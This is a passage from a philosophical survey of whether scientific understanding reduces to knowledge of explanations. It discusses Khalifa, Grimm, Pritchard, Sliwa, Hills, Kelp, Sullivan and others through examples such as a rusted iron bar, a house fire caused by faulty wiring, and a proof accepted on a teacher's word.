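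De Regt and Höhl describe Khalifa's main scientific example in their review, *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*. James Bjorken had mathematical laws that explained some puzzling results about how particles scatter. On Khalifa's account, Bjorken still fell short of the understanding physicists were looking for, because nobody had worked out the underlying physics and there was too little experimental evidence. Richard Feynman then supplied a model of what was happening inside the particles, which improved physicists' understanding by the Nexus Principle. When they compared his model with its rivals and it came out ahead, their understanding also improved by the Scientific Knowledge Principle.

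### What "good" adds to "true"

In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa distinguishes whether an explanation is correct from whether it is good. An incorrect explanation can be simple, powerful and fruitful, and can agree with all the evidence. For example, a doctor may make a very reasonable diagnosis that happens to be wrong, and so misunderstand why her patient has these symptoms. Being good in this sense therefore cannot make up for being false.

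An explanation can be correct but poor. Oxygen helps to explain every fire, but it is seldom the best explanation of one, partly because oxygen is so often present without fire. Among correct explanations, a good one identifies what mattered in the case at hand. It may also be deeper than the others. Strevens cites Peter Railton's proposal that an explanation improves as it traces an event's causes further back in time, and Strevens's own proposal that, other things being equal, a more abstract causal account is deeper. These standards can conflict, since tracing causes further back adds information and abstraction removes it.

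Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, argues that finding explanations is a scientific goal in its own right, and that scientists cannot replace it with the goal of finding simple or unifying hypotheses.

Someone can know a good explanation without knowing that it is good. Suppose she has heard only one explanation of the rust, and it happens to be the best. She knows the best explanation, but she has nothing to compare it with, so she may not know that it is the best.

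Khalifa's 2011 analysis requires more than this, because a person must also know that her explanation is the best available and say what makes it so. Strevens and the 2012 version instead require her to grasp or know that the explanation is correct, and its quality affects how well she understands. The 2017 theory lies in between. A person can have minimal understanding without any view about how good her explanation is, but she understands better once she knows which explanations are better, because those facts belong to the nexus.

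The 2011 requirement seems too strong for everyday cases. A child who sees a ball smash a window understands why it broke, though she might have trouble saying why this explanation is the best. Still, a person who has compared several explanations seems to be in a better position than one who accepted the first she heard. The 2017 theory accommodates both points by holding that comparing explanations improves understanding but isn't required for it.

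### Three explanations of a rusted bar

An iron bar has rusted in a shed. An identical bar, kept in a dry cupboard, has not. Here are three candidate explanations:

- *Damp air.* Moisture from the air formed a film of water on the bar, and the wet iron reacted with oxygen. This is true, and it is the best of the three.
- *Oxygen.* The bar rusted because there was oxygen in the shed. This is correct, since without oxygen the bar would not have rusted, but it is poor, because the other bar had just as much oxygen.
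- *The leak.* Rain dripped onto the bar through a hole in the roof. This is false, because it never rained while the bar was there. But the hole is directly above the bar, and until somebody checks the weather records the evidence favours the leak.

Five people consider why the bar rusted. Tess knows the chemistry of rust, has checked the weather records and compared the two bars, and concludes that damp air was responsible. A chemist told Tom that damp air made the bar rust, but Tom doesn't know how damp air does that. Gus knows the chemistry but has never been near the shed, and guesses that the air was damp. Omar knows that iron needs oxygen to rust but has never heard that water matters. Lena looks carefully at the shed before anyone has checked the weather, and concludes that the roof leaked.

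| | 2011 analysis | 2012 analysis | Strevens | 2017 theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tess: damp air, tested | Understands | Understands | Understands | Understands well |
| Tom: damp air, told | Does not understand | Understands a little | Barely understands, if at all | Minimal understanding |
| Gus: damp air, guessed | Does not understand | Does not understand | Left open | Minimal understanding |
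| Omar: oxygen | Does not understand | Understands a little | Understands in part, at best | Minimal understanding |
| Lena: the leak | May understand | Does not understand | Does not understand, in the usual sense | Does not understand |

Everyone agrees about Tess, but the accounts differ on Tom. He knows that the damp air explains the rust, which is enough for understanding on the 2012 version. He fails on the 2011 analysis because he can't say what makes the explanation the best one, and he falls short on Strevens's view because he does not see how damp air leads to rust.

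Gus believes the right explanation but doesn't know it, so on Khalifa's 2017 theory he has minimal understanding. Strevens declines to say whether a person needs good grounds to grasp something, which leaves Gus's case open. De Regt and Höhl find Khalifa's minimum very weak because it requires no evaluation at all. Khalifa can reply that in most situations it would still be wrong to say "Gus understands why the bar rusted", because Gus is too far from the ideal.

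It is unclear whether Tom or Gus understands better. Gus has the fuller account of how the rust formed, but Tom's belief is safer because it comes from an expert. Khalifa accepts that when other things are not equal, as here, there may be no clear answer unless the situation makes one consideration more important than the other. De Regt and Höhl do see an advantage in Khalifa's appeal to *scientific* knowledge. If scientific understanding were just knowledge of a scientific explanation, Tom would have it merely by listening to the chemist.

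Lena's case is the hardest for the 2011 analysis. She may know that the leak is the best explanation anyone has, and she can say why. She fails the analysis only if "correctly explain" in the third condition implies that the explanation is true. In a later footnote, Khalifa lists his 2011 paper with Elgin's work as holding that understanding need not be factive, meaning that it does not require truth. If so, Lena may understand why the bar rusted and then stop understanding when someone looks up the weather, which is hard to accept because nothing about the bar has changed.

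On Strevens's view, Lena understands only in a narrow, purely psychological sense, because she grasps something that *would* explain the rust if it were true. He thinks people rarely use the word that way. Nobody would say without heavy qualification that young-earth creationists, who believe a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year, understand how it formed. Khalifa's openness about unobservable things does not help Lena either, since anyone can see whether a roof is leaking.

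### Does understanding need a theory of its own?

Khalifa concludes from the received view that philosophers can capture everything worth saying about scientific understanding by describing how people know scientific explanations. In 2012 he defended this claim against three rival accounts, one by Grimm, one by de Regt, and one by de Regt and Dennis Dieks. He argued that older ideas about explanation could replace each account without loss.

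Grimm holds that understanding requires the ability to anticipate the effects of a change, and Khalifa answers that Woodward had already built this into his theory of explanation. De Regt holds that a scientist must be able to use her theory to construct explanations. Khalifa says that for explanations of Hempel's kind, this ability is skill in deduction, and he doubts that we need a theory of understanding to learn that.

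Similarly, he holds that a person has the "aha" feeling when she believes she knows an explanation, and that the feeling misleads her when that belief is false. He doubts that philosophers need to account for the feeling, since they don't expect a theory of causation to describe what causation feels like.

Khalifa's argument is a challenge more than a proof, because it puts the burden on his opponents to find something about understanding that a theory of explanatory knowledge leaves out. His case therefore depends on how much such a theory contains. In a review titled *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Ylikoski (2019) thinks that Khalifa's contains too little, and that its shallow account of explanation leads to a thin theory of understanding. Khalifa says so little about what an explanation is that readers can supply whatever theory they like. This is a sensible way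 to avoid arguments about explanation, but it means that he cannot discuss how to weigh one merit of an explanation against another, such as Railton's fuller history against Strevens's abstraction.

Ylikoski also thinks that Khalifa dismisses the feeling of understanding too quickly. People use it to decide whether to keep asking questions and whether they know enough to explain something to others. The feeling may be badly calibrated, but it is hard to imagine an advanced mind managing without something like it. Lena's feeling that she understands could stop her from checking the weather records, and calling it a false belief does not explain why people stop looking when they do.

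Ylikoski's other complaint is that scientists have to understand theories, models and graphs as well as the things these represent, and must work out how the two relate. Strevens answers part of this with his account of "understanding with" a theory. A person understands with a theory when they can use it to explain a range of phenomena, or at least follow such explanations. The theory need not be true, as long as the explanations *would* be correct if it were, which fits the historian who understands phlogiston theory. Strevens's account still uses only explanation and grasping, and Ylikoski thinks the received view could in principle accommodate both of the points he raises against it.

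De Regt and Höhl raise a more basic objection, about grasping. Khalifa regards "grasping" as a buzzword for some state more or less like scientific knowledge. They reply that he assumes, without argument, that there is nothing more to discover about it, though research in psychology or neuroscience might show that there is. The disagreement depends on cases like Tom's. Khalifa is right if Tom only needs more facts about iron and water. But if Tom could learn all those facts from the chemist and still not understand why the bar rusted, the received view has left out grasping.

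## Can someone know the explanation and still not understand?

Critics of reductionism describe many people like Tom, who heard from a chemist that damp air made the bar rust. These people believe the right explanation on excellent authority and still don't seem to understand.

In an example from Grimm, a driver finds that all the gauges in his car are dead, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. The driver now has a very good reason to believe that the gauges are dead because of the switch, but he has no idea how a switch could do that.

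Someone who dips litmus paper in vinegar may know that it turned red because vinegar is an acid, yet be unable to say how acids change its colour. Skow, in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, holds that knowing the answer to a why-question is not sufficient for understanding why. If so, philosophers cannot reject a theory of explanation merely because someone could know the explanations it counts as correct without gaining any understanding.

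Then there is Pritchard's child, who has only his father's word that faulty wiring burned their house down.

Grimm also gives a mathematical case, in which a pupil accepts a proof on his teacher's word. Suppose the theorem is that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by six. The teacher says that one of the three is always a multiple of three, that at least one is even, and that the theorem follows. The pupil believes each statement because she is usually right. If she adds that any number divisible by both two and three is divisible by six, he believes that too. Grimm thinks the teacher could keep adding statements indefinitely without the pupil ever seeing why the theorem is true. Grimm describes simple belief as assent, a mental "yes" to a statement, and says that a person can assent to any number of statements without grasping how one thing depends on another.

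### Does the child just know too little?

In *Understanding and Knowing*, Sliwa sets out the critics' argument about the fire in four steps:

1. Father and child both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring.
2. If they both know this, they have the same propositional knowledge about why it burned down.
3. If they have the same propositional knowledge about why it burned down, they both know why it did.
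4. The father understands why it burned down, and the child does not.

If all four are true, the difference between father and child is not a difference in what they know, and knowing why is not enough for understanding why.

Sliwa rejects the second step, because father and child knew different things before they heard about the wiring. The father knew that insulation can fray and that bad cables can overheat or give off sparks. He also knew that cigarettes, candles and unattended heaters cause fires, and that some people start fires to commit insurance fraud. The child knew roughly that people light some fires on purpose and that others just happen, as when lightning strikes a tree. They therefore learned different things from the same sentence. The father could rule out fraud, a heater or a cigarette, though he might still wonder whether a fuse or a cable was at fault. The child learned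 little more than that nobody had lit the fire, and he could not rule out that the television had exploded.

On this account, understanding comes in degrees because understanding something better is simply knowing more about why it happened.

A critic will object that the child has no understanding of the fire at all. Sliwa replies that this depends on how we imagine him. If he has some idea of what faulty wiring is, then he has some understanding of the fire. If he has no idea, and for all he knows "faulty wiring" means that lightning struck the house, then he doesn't understand why the house burned down. But then he doesn't know that faulty wiring was the cause either. He knows only that the cause was something adults call "faulty wiring".

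It sounds natural to say "John knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why", which should be a contradiction if knowing why is enough for understanding why. Sliwa suggests that contrasting the two words may raise the amount of knowledge that "understands" requires. Alternatively, the speaker may mean only that John knows a certain *sentence* to be true. On her later account, understanding why requires enough knowledge why. This explains the remark more simply, because John may know the cause without knowing enough about it.

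This reply works well for the child, the driver and the person with the litmus paper, who each lack a fact that we could supply. The driver doesn't know that the gauges get their power through the ignition switch. The person with the litmus paper doesn't know that its dye changes colour when it takes up hydrogen ions, which acids release. Both would probably understand if somebody told them. The pupil is a harder case, because his teacher has already told him everything.

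### Palmira's regress

Palmira argues that Sliwa's later version leads to an infinite regress. On that version, the possibilities that a person must rule out depend on the context, and not every possibility matters. Someone considering whether slavery is permissible can ignore the possibility that aliens have blue beards, but she had better exclude the possibility that some people are slaves by nature. Palmira then reasons roughly as follows:

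1. On Sliwa's view, a person understands why something is so if and only if she recognises and excludes the possibilities that are relevant in her context.
2. If she understands, she does not do this by sheer luck. She must know enough about the context to take the relevant possibilities into account.
3. But knowing enough about the context is also a matter of recognising and excluding possibilities, and a further context settles which ones.
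4. She must therefore know enough about the further context as well, and so on without end.

It would follow that nobody understands anything without excluding infinitely many possibilities.

One of Sliwa's own examples, which Palmira discusses, suggests how she can resist the second step. Jones and Smith both hear that a friend has died of small cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. Smith, a doctor, can rule out other types that Jones has never heard of. Palmira takes this to show that people need knowledge of the context, which here is a medical one. But Smith can rule out the other cancers because she studied medicine, not by luck, and she can do so without knowing anything about the conversation in which someone says that she understands. A man can be tall for a jockey without knowing that anybody is comparing him with jockeys. In the same way, the context can determine how much Smith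 has to know without being something she has to know about.

The third step is also doubtful. Sliwa said that the context settles how much knowledge is enough for *understanding*. Palmira applies the same rule to knowledge of contexts, but Sliwa need not accept that extension, so the regress looks avoidable. Sliwa's more pressing difficulty is that, as she admits, she has no worked-out way of measuring amounts of knowledge.

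### Can understanding improve without new knowledge?

In *Is understanding reducible?*, Ross (2018) accepts that understanding may reduce to other states of mind, but denies that it reduces to knowledge alone. He recommends comparing how well people understand instead of asking whether they understand outright. What counts as understanding climate change outright may differ between a school class and an academic conference, but the academic understands it better than the pupil by either standard.

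If the extent of a person's understanding depends wholly on what she knows, then three things follow:

- Her understanding can improve directly only if she gains knowledge or connects what she knows better.
- It can get worse directly only if she loses knowledge or the connections between pieces of it.
- It gets worse if she goes on believing something that contributes to it but no longer knows it.

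Ross tests these principles with an example that assumes, for the sake of argument, that eating meat is wrong. Annie, Brian and Carl start with the same knowledge and respond to evidence in the same way. They know that certain industries, such as petroleum, produce methane, that methane heats the planet, and that it is wrong to support industries that harm the environment. None of them thinks that the meat industry does harm. Then Annie sees a headline in the *New York Times* about the meat industry's methane emissions. Brian sees a similar headline on a conspiracy website, among articles about fake Moon landings and the death of Paul McCartney in 1966. Without reading further, both come to believe that the meat industry produces methane, and infer that it is wrong in the same way as the petroleum industry. Carl sees no headline.

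Ross argues that Brian does not know that the meat industry produces methane, because his source is so unreliable. But Brian now understands better than Carl why eating meat is wrong, since he can give a rudimentary correct explanation and Carl can give none. Brian and Carl started with equal understanding, so Brian's improved through a true belief that is not knowledge. Ross adds that Brian understands as well as Annie, because they believe the same things and would give the same explanation. If Annie learned that her newspaper was full of errors that day but stubbornly kept her belief, she might lose her knowledge without understanding any less.

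A reductionist could look for other knowledge that Brian has. Perhaps he knew that if the meat industry produced methane, it would be harmful, but Carl knew that too. Perhaps Brian now knows that the industry harms the environment, even though he doesn't know about the methane. Ross replies that people do not generally gain knowledge this way. Someone may know that the butler is the murderer if his fingerprints are on the knife, but believe for bad reasons that they are. She does not then know that the butler did it, even if he did. Or perhaps Brian knows that, according to a source he trusts, the meat industry produces methane. But Annie knows the same about her source and also knows about the methane, so this would not explain why she and Brian understand equally well.

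The claim that Brian understands as well as Annie is easier to dispute than the claim that he understands better than Carl. On Khalifa's 2017 theory, Brian gains some understanding by believing a correct explanation, but Annie gains more because her belief is safer. Ross doubts that slight differences in a source's reliability could make a difference to understanding that nobody would notice, though he admits he has no decisive argument. Such unnoticed differences seem acceptable, since people often misjudge how well they understand. But Khalifa's theory does not help Sliwa, because on it Brian can still understand a little without knowing. She would do better to say that Brian's understanding has not improved at all. Grimm would probably support her, since he thinks that a reader cannot come to understand why something happened from an author who made up the facts, even if they all turn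 out to be true.

Brian is not someone who knows an explanation and fails to understand, so his case does not refute the claim that knowledge is sufficient for understanding. But it does undermine Sliwa's defense of that claim, which traces differences in understanding to differences in knowledge.

### How much of the mechanism must a person know?

Pritchard says the child lacks understanding because he cannot see how the wiring caused the fire. Grimm objects that this demands too much. The child may grasp that the house would not have burned down if the wires had been sound. The fire chief understands much better because he also knows how the wires started the fire, but Grimm thinks the difference is one of degree.

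Grimm gives the example of a cook whose eyes water as he chops onions. The cook thinks he understands why, and he knows that the time of day and the colour of his shirt have nothing to do with it. A chemist could add that chopping breaks down certain sulfur compounds and releases them into the air. She could therefore predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would also make him cry, and that an onion bred without them would not. But if the cook needs to know the chemistry to understand, then the chemist would seem to need to know the underlying physics. Grimm concludes that requiring knowledge of the mechanism would rule out much of the understanding we ordinarily think we have.

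Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, defends a version of the demand that is easier to meet. It relies on a distinction that Skow draws elsewhere between two ways of following up an explanation. Suppose that Suzy threw a rock because Billy has been ignoring her. Someone can ask why Billy has been ignoring her, and so go one step further back. Or he can ask what Billy's ignoring her has to do with throwing a rock. This second question, which we can call the link question, is about how the cause and the effect are connected. Lawler uses it in the following argument:

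1. To know why something is so is to know that it is so because of something else.
2. A person can know this without being able to answer the link question.
3. To understand why something is so, she must be able to give at least a rudimentary answer to the link question.
4. So understanding why requires information that knowing why does not.

The second step does not depend on testimony. A scientist may use reliable methods to establish that adding oxygen was the decisive factor in a chemical reaction, but have only guesses about how it worked. Researchers often discover one important part of a causal process before the others. A person can also know that a rock hit the ground at 4.4 metres per second because someone dropped it from a height of one metre, without knowing anything about the law of gravitation that connects the height to the speed.

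Sliwa and Grimm both suspect that people who can't answer the link question don't really believe the explanation. Lawler replies that Pritchard's child knows roughly what faulty wiring is, and may even have guesses about how it starts fires, but doesn't know what happened in this house. Grimm suggests that nobody can believe "the house burned down because of the wiring" without grasping that a change in the wiring would have made a difference. Lawler offers a counterexample. If Anne and Bob shoot Carl at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, then he died because Anne shot him, although he would have died anyway. Grimm could answer that Anne's shot would have made a difference if Bob had not fired. But this complicates the requirement, making it less plausible that everyone who believes a simple "because" statement meets it.

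The third step is easier to resist, because Lawler treats it as widely accepted and does not argue for it. Grimm's cook seems to understand why his eyes are watering, at least when the question is whether he is upset. On Lawler's view he needs to know slightly more, perhaps only that onions give off a gas that irritates the eyes, so the view still allows for everyday understanding. But we can then ask what an irritating gas has to do with tears, and it is not obvious why understanding requires an answer to the first link question but not the second.

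Even if the argument succeeds, it does less damage to reductionism than it seems to. Lawler distinguishes *shallow* knowledge why, which is knowing the cause but nothing about its link to the effect, from knowledge of both. A reductionist can say that understanding why is the fuller kind of knowledge. Lawler does not accept this outright, because understanding might also require an ability or a special attitude. But the argument shows only that the minimum knowledge needed to understand why is greater than the minimum needed to know why. Sliwa's later version of reductionism allows for this.

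### When there is nothing left to tell

The pupil with the proof knows the theorem and the steps, and he knows from his teacher that the theorem follows from them. But he does not see that it follows. Grimm mentions a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept an extra premise, that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise is still no closer to drawing the conclusion. Sliwa replied that the child lacked some propositional knowledge, but this reply is much less convincing for the pupil.

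A reductionist can also appeal to Kelp's account, on which understanding requires a person's beliefs to rest on one another in the right way. If a pupil knows every step of a proof but believes the theorem because his teacher said so, and not because of the steps, his knowledge is complete but too badly connected for understanding.

Grimm's own reply is that there is more than one way to know something. Someone who reads on a calculator that 207 and 86 make 293 knows that they do. If we told her that the sum could not have been anything else, she would know that too. But someone who does the addition sees that it must be so. Philosophers call this a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge through reason alone, and nobody denies that it is knowledge. Grimm suggested in 2006 that belief can likewise be thin or thick, and that thick belief combines assent with grasping. In his later paper, he says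 that a person who understands knows *of* the wiring and the fire how a change in one would affect the other. She knows a relationship in the world, and believing the statement that describes it is secondary.

On this view, the critics' argument about the fire goes wrong at its third step, which says that people with the same propositional knowledge about the cause both know why in every sense that matters. Sliwa notices this option but does not take it, because she hopes to explain all understanding in terms of propositional knowledge, without the obscure notion of grasping. Grimm keeps the claim that understanding is knowledge, but holds that this knowledge involves grasping. His comparison with a priori knowledge is most helpful for the proof, where the pupil could work everything out by reasoning. Nobody can discover by reason alone that frayed cables start fires, so the driver and the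 child need evidence or testimony as well as a grasp of how things depend on one another. Some philosophers, including Alison Hills, think the pupil lacks an ability, and Grimm describes grasping partly as the ability to answer Woodward's what-if questions.

### Is understanding an achievement?

The teacher can give the pupil every statement in the proof, but he has to see the connection himself. Pritchard thinks something similar is true of all understanding why, and that this distinguishes it from knowledge.

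In Lawler's reconstruction of Pritchard's argument, a cognitive achievement is a true belief that a person reaches mainly through her own ability. A lucky guess is not an achievement, and neither is an archer's hit if it happened only because a gust of wind corrected the shot. Because very easy successes hardly count as achievements, Pritchard adds that in a *strong* achievement the person overcomes a significant obstacle or uses significant ability. Sherlock Holmes reads clues without effort, but this is still a strong achievement because it takes great skill.

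Now suppose that a reliable friend tells Tina that Julien has hiccups. Tina knows that he has them, but her knowledge is not an achievement of hers, because most of the credit for her true belief belongs to the friend. If the friend adds that Julien has hiccups because he ate his lunch too fast, she also knows why he has them, and again she deserves little of the credit. According to Pritchard, understanding why requires an explanatory story about how the cause produced the effect. The person has to piece this story together herself and cannot rely mainly on someone else's word. He concludes that understanding why is a strong achievement and that knowing why need not be one.

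J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon object that understanding is sometimes easy. Someone who notices that her stopped tumble dryer is unplugged immediately understands why it stopped. Lawler defends Pritchard by arguing that she still has to apply what she knows about cables, sockets and electricity, and finds this easy only because she has learned it so well. Someone seeing a dryer for the first time would find it harder.

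But Lawler thinks other easy cases do refute Pritchard. Suppose someone tells Tina that chopping onions releases an irritant gas, which stimulates tears. She now has a rudimentary story about how the cause produces the effect, which Pritchard allows is enough for limited understanding. Yet she got the story entirely by being told, and grasping it took no more than following a slightly complicated sentence. In another case, from Daniel Whiting, a father sees his son knock over a glass of milk and understands why there is milk on the floor. Whiting says the father does not even have to put two and two together. Lawler thinks the father does have to connect what the boy did with the milk on the floor, but that the connection is so simple that making it is no great feat.

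If these cases are sound, some understanding is a strong achievement and some is not. The same is true of knowing why, once a person knows both the cause and how it is linked to its effect, so achievement does not distinguish understanding from knowing why. Pritchard could reply that limited understanding is not understanding proper, but he would then have to say that the father does not properly understand why there is milk on the floor.

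## Does understanding require an ability that knowledge does not?

While Pritchard's idea of achievement concerns how a person came to understand, another proposal concerns what she can do once she understands. The pupil who accepts a proof on his teacher's word can repeat every line but could not prove a similar theorem or say which step would fail if the three numbers were not consecutive. Several philosophers conclude that he lacks an ability.

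### Answering what-if questions

Grimm describes this as the ability to answer Woodward's what-if questions, about how one thing would change if another were different. The philosopher Brian Skyrms put the idea as a question about which other variables will wiggle if you wiggle one.

The driver with the dead gauges can probably say what would have happened if his ignition switch had been sound, but he doesn't know what would happen if somebody ran a wire from the battery straight to the gauges. The mechanic can say that they would work again, because she knows that the switch normally passes current to them. Grimm thinks this ability also helps explain why people value understanding so highly, since a person who knows what would change an outcome can often bring about the outcome she wants, as the mechanic can when she fixes the gauges.

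This test leaves open how many what-if questions a person must be able to answer, and which ones. Hills is more specific.

### Hills's six abilities

Hills thinks that a person who grasps how a reason supports a conclusion can manipulate the relationship between them, for instance by drawing inferences from it. She calls this ability "cognitive control". Her example is that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. Someone could believe this on another person's word and have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion.

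On Hills's account, a person who understands why giving to charity is right must believe that it is right and believe the correct reason. In suitable circumstances, she must also have six abilities. Suppose that Ruth has them all:

1. *Following an explanation that someone else gives.* A friend points out that some people cannot afford food and that Ruth could feed one of them at little cost to herself. Ruth sees why this makes giving right.
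2. *Explaining it in her own words.* When her son asks why she gives, she can tell him without repeating her friend's sentences.
3. *Drawing the conclusion from the reason.* If she learns that we owe help to the very needy, she can conclude that giving to charity is right.
4. *Drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason.* If she learns that we owe company to people who are badly lonely, she can conclude that it is right to visit them.
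5. *Giving the reason for the conclusion.* If she learns that giving to charity is right, she can explain this by what we owe the needy and not, say, by the tax relief.
6. *Giving a similar reason for a similar conclusion.* If she learns that it is right to visit a lonely neighbour, she can explain that we owe him company.

Someone who has only memorised Hills's sentence about charity can pass some of these tests. Given either the reason or the conclusion, he can recite the other. The fourth and sixth abilities are harder to fake, because the sentence does not mention loneliness. Grimm describes a similar example from Hills, in which a person believes on good authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming methods. If someone then asks him about fish, or about animals that farmers treat better, he may not know what to say.

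A reductionist can reply that the man who memorised the sentence knows too little about fish. Amber Riaz, whom Sullivan (2018) quotes in *Understanding: not know-how*, suggests that someone who fully understands why something is so has a kind of "hyper-knowledge". Such a person also knows why slightly different things are so, and why the differences between the cases call for different judgments. On this view, Ruth knows more things than he does. But she may never have thought about lonely neighbours until someone asked her. If so, it is more natural to say she could work out the answer than that she knew it all along.

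### Representations that a person can modify

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Wilkenfeld replaces the theory with a mental representation, which could be as simple as a rough mental map.

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, quotes Wilkenfeld's definition, which says that a person understands an object if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways to produce another representation of the same object. The new representation must let her draw effective inferences about the object or manipulate it effectively. The context in which we attribute understanding determines which modifications matter and how effective the results must be. Teachers discussing an exam might say that a pupil understands the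 geography of Scotland, but a committee hiring a geography professor would not.

A car mechanic illustrates the definition. Suppose she pictures an engine with its fuel pump under the bonnet, then finds that this car's pump is inside the fuel tank. She moves the pump in her mental picture and can still work out why the engine is getting no fuel. Someone who had only memorised a list of faults for one model could not work this out.

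Kelp objects that a person can have a flexible representation of something without understanding it. He imagines a woman who makes up a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can extend the story to new cases and correct small errors in it, but it does not help her understand how the elephant evolved. Wilkenfeld could answer that inferences from a false story are not effective, since she would look for fossils in the wrong places. Kelp anticipates this by adding that the story might happen to be true. But then she fails to understand because she is right by luck, so the example does not show that a person can understand without the ability.

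### A being that knows everything

Kelp's other example does challenge the need for an ability. He imagines a being who knows everything there is to know but cannot draw inferences, make predictions or manipulate representations. These abilities would be of no use to it, because it already knows what every inference would show. Kelp finds it plausible that such a being understands everything, and concludes that understanding does not require the ability to manipulate representations.

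The example counts more strongly against some ability accounts than others. The being lacks what Wilkenfeld requires and cannot draw the conclusions in Hills's third and fourth tests. But it knows the answer to every what-if question, so it passes Woodward's test if that test requires only correct answers.

Kelp also assumes that the being's beliefs rest on one another in the right way, because on his account unconnected knowledge gives little understanding. But someone who believes a theorem because of the steps of its proof seems to have inferred it from them. If so, it is hard to see how a being that cannot infer anything could have well-connected knowledge. Kelp could reply that one belief can rest on another even if the believer cannot draw new inferences, but this claim is difficult to test against intuitions about an all-knowing mind.

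Ordinary people cannot store the answer to every what-if question, so those who can answer a wide range of them must be able to work some out. Kelp can accept this and still hold that the ability is only how limited minds make up for not knowing everything.

### Does ordinary knowledge need the same abilities?

Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities but denies that this sets it apart from knowledge. In her version of Pritchard's fire, old nine-volt batteries from the smoke detectors sparked and set fire to the box they were kept in. The fire marshal explains this to the homeowner, who remembers touching such a battery with his tongue as a boy and feeling a jolt. The homeowner understands why the house burned down, but his young daughter, whom he tells only that old batteries caught fire, does not.

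Many philosophers say that someone who understands something has know-how that someone who only knows it lacks. Sullivan thinks that this runs together several meanings of "ability". A beginner who happens to produce a vase while fiddling with clay does not have the ability to make vases, which requires reliable success when conditions vary. Many philosophers think that knowledge requires this reliability too. Mel knows that a traffic light is red only if he would also have got the colour right had it been green. He can tell the colours apart by sight without making any decision, whereas a good detective uses judgment to tell honest witnesses from liars. Both abilities lead to knowledge *that* something is the case. Centring clay on a potter's wheel requires a different sort of ability, because it involves handling objects, and no number of instructional videos can guarantee that a person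 will be able to do it.

Sullivan argues that Hills's six abilities resemble Mel's and the detective's, not the potter's. To follow an explanation, the daughter has to comprehend sentences, which she also does when she learns from her father what caused the fire. Explaining something in her own words is a way of answering a question, and she can already answer questions such as "Did matches cause the fire?" If her father adds that nine-volt batteries spark more easily than AA batteries, she can tell a friend that the batteries in the box were made differently and sometimes spark. If the friend asks why that difference causes sparks, she won't know, but she has still given a simple explanation.

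Drawing a conclusion from a reason is like the detective's inference that a witness is reliable. Sullivan sees no difference in kind between solving a complex mathematical problem, which may seem to require a special skill, and counting to ten, which requires only knowing which number follows which. She also points out that someone can understand why one step of a proof follows another without being able to complete the proof.

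Sullivan treats the remaining abilities, which concern similar cases, as part of the reliability that any knowledge requires. If the homeowner knows that nine-volt batteries caused the fire, he must be able to judge correctly in slightly different conditions. He could conclude that AA batteries would not have started it, and explain why the fire would still have happened if newspapers had surrounded the batteries. Sullivan does not require him to explain something entirely new. A person can understand why electrons are attracted to positive charges without being able to explain a newly discovered behaviour of electrons.

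According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khalifa also grants that understanding involves abilities, but calls them "especially unspecial". Scientists routinely discard inadequate explanations when they test explanations against one another. On his view, Marshall and Warren needed only the ordinary ability to compare bacteria with other possible causes in order to understand ulcers.

Sullivan's argument is weakest where it moves from having a reliable belief to being able to reason about similar cases. The daughter's belief about the batteries is reliable because her father is reliable. If the box had contained AA batteries, the house would not have burned down and he would not have told her that it had. But it does not follow that she can work out what AA batteries would have done.

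### Using an ability and gaining one

Morita develops this objection by arguing that a person has to use cognitive abilities to gain knowledge, for example by judging whom to trust, but acquires abilities concerning a subject when she comes to understand it. We therefore judge whether she knows something by how she formed her belief, and whether she understands it by what she can now do.

In Morita's main example, Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that an ammonia molecule is polar, meaning that one end is slightly negative and the other slightly positive, because of its shape. The nitrogen atom sits at the top of a low pyramid with three hydrogen atoms at its base. Alice's teacher recommended the book and she has good reason to trust it, so she knows that the shape causes the polarity. But she may be unable to say what would happen if the molecule were flat, with the nitrogen in the middle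 of a triangle of hydrogens. The nitrogen pulls electrons away from each hydrogen, and in a flat molecule the three pulls would cancel, so it would not be polar. She may also be unable to infer from the bent shape of a water molecule that water is polar. Making that inference is an instance of Hills's fourth ability.

Sliwa would say that Alice merely lacks a piece of knowledge, about how the pulls combine. Morita distinguishes this reply from Sullivan's and argues only against Sullivan's. But he adds that Bob, who has read the same book and has the same background knowledge, might be able to answer the question when Alice cannot. If that is possible, what they knew beforehand does not explain the difference. Morita accepts that their abilities would then seem to have differed before they opened the book, and he leaves open what the extra ability was. A natural candidate is skill at drawing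 conclusions, which people also use to gain ordinary knowledge. This would support Sullivan's claim that understanding involves no special *kind* of ability, and Morita's claim that a person can know a cause without being able to apply such an ability to it.

In *Is knowledge of causes sufficient for understanding?*, Hu (2019) defends the more modest claim that knowing the cause of something brings at least a rudimentary understanding of why it happened. Morita sets out the argument, which starts with a child who pushes a toy car and says it is moving because she pushed it. If she has no idea what would have happened had she not pushed it, she does not really know that the push moved it.

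Hu argues that, in general, knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives. To know that an animal is a zebra, a person must be able to rule out that it is a lion. Likewise, to know that the push moved the car, the child must be able to rule out that it moved because she was humming. If she can rule out the humming, she can also say that the car would have moved without it. So anyone who knows a cause can already answer some what-if questions.

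Morita agrees with each step but thinks the child can answer because she already had the concept of causation. Morita can likewise say that a car crash near the station would have happened even if the cat had not sat on the keyboard, with no idea what caused the crash. So being able to answer such a question is not enough for knowing the cause. But Hu needs only the claim that everyone who knows the cause has the ability, whenever they acquired it.

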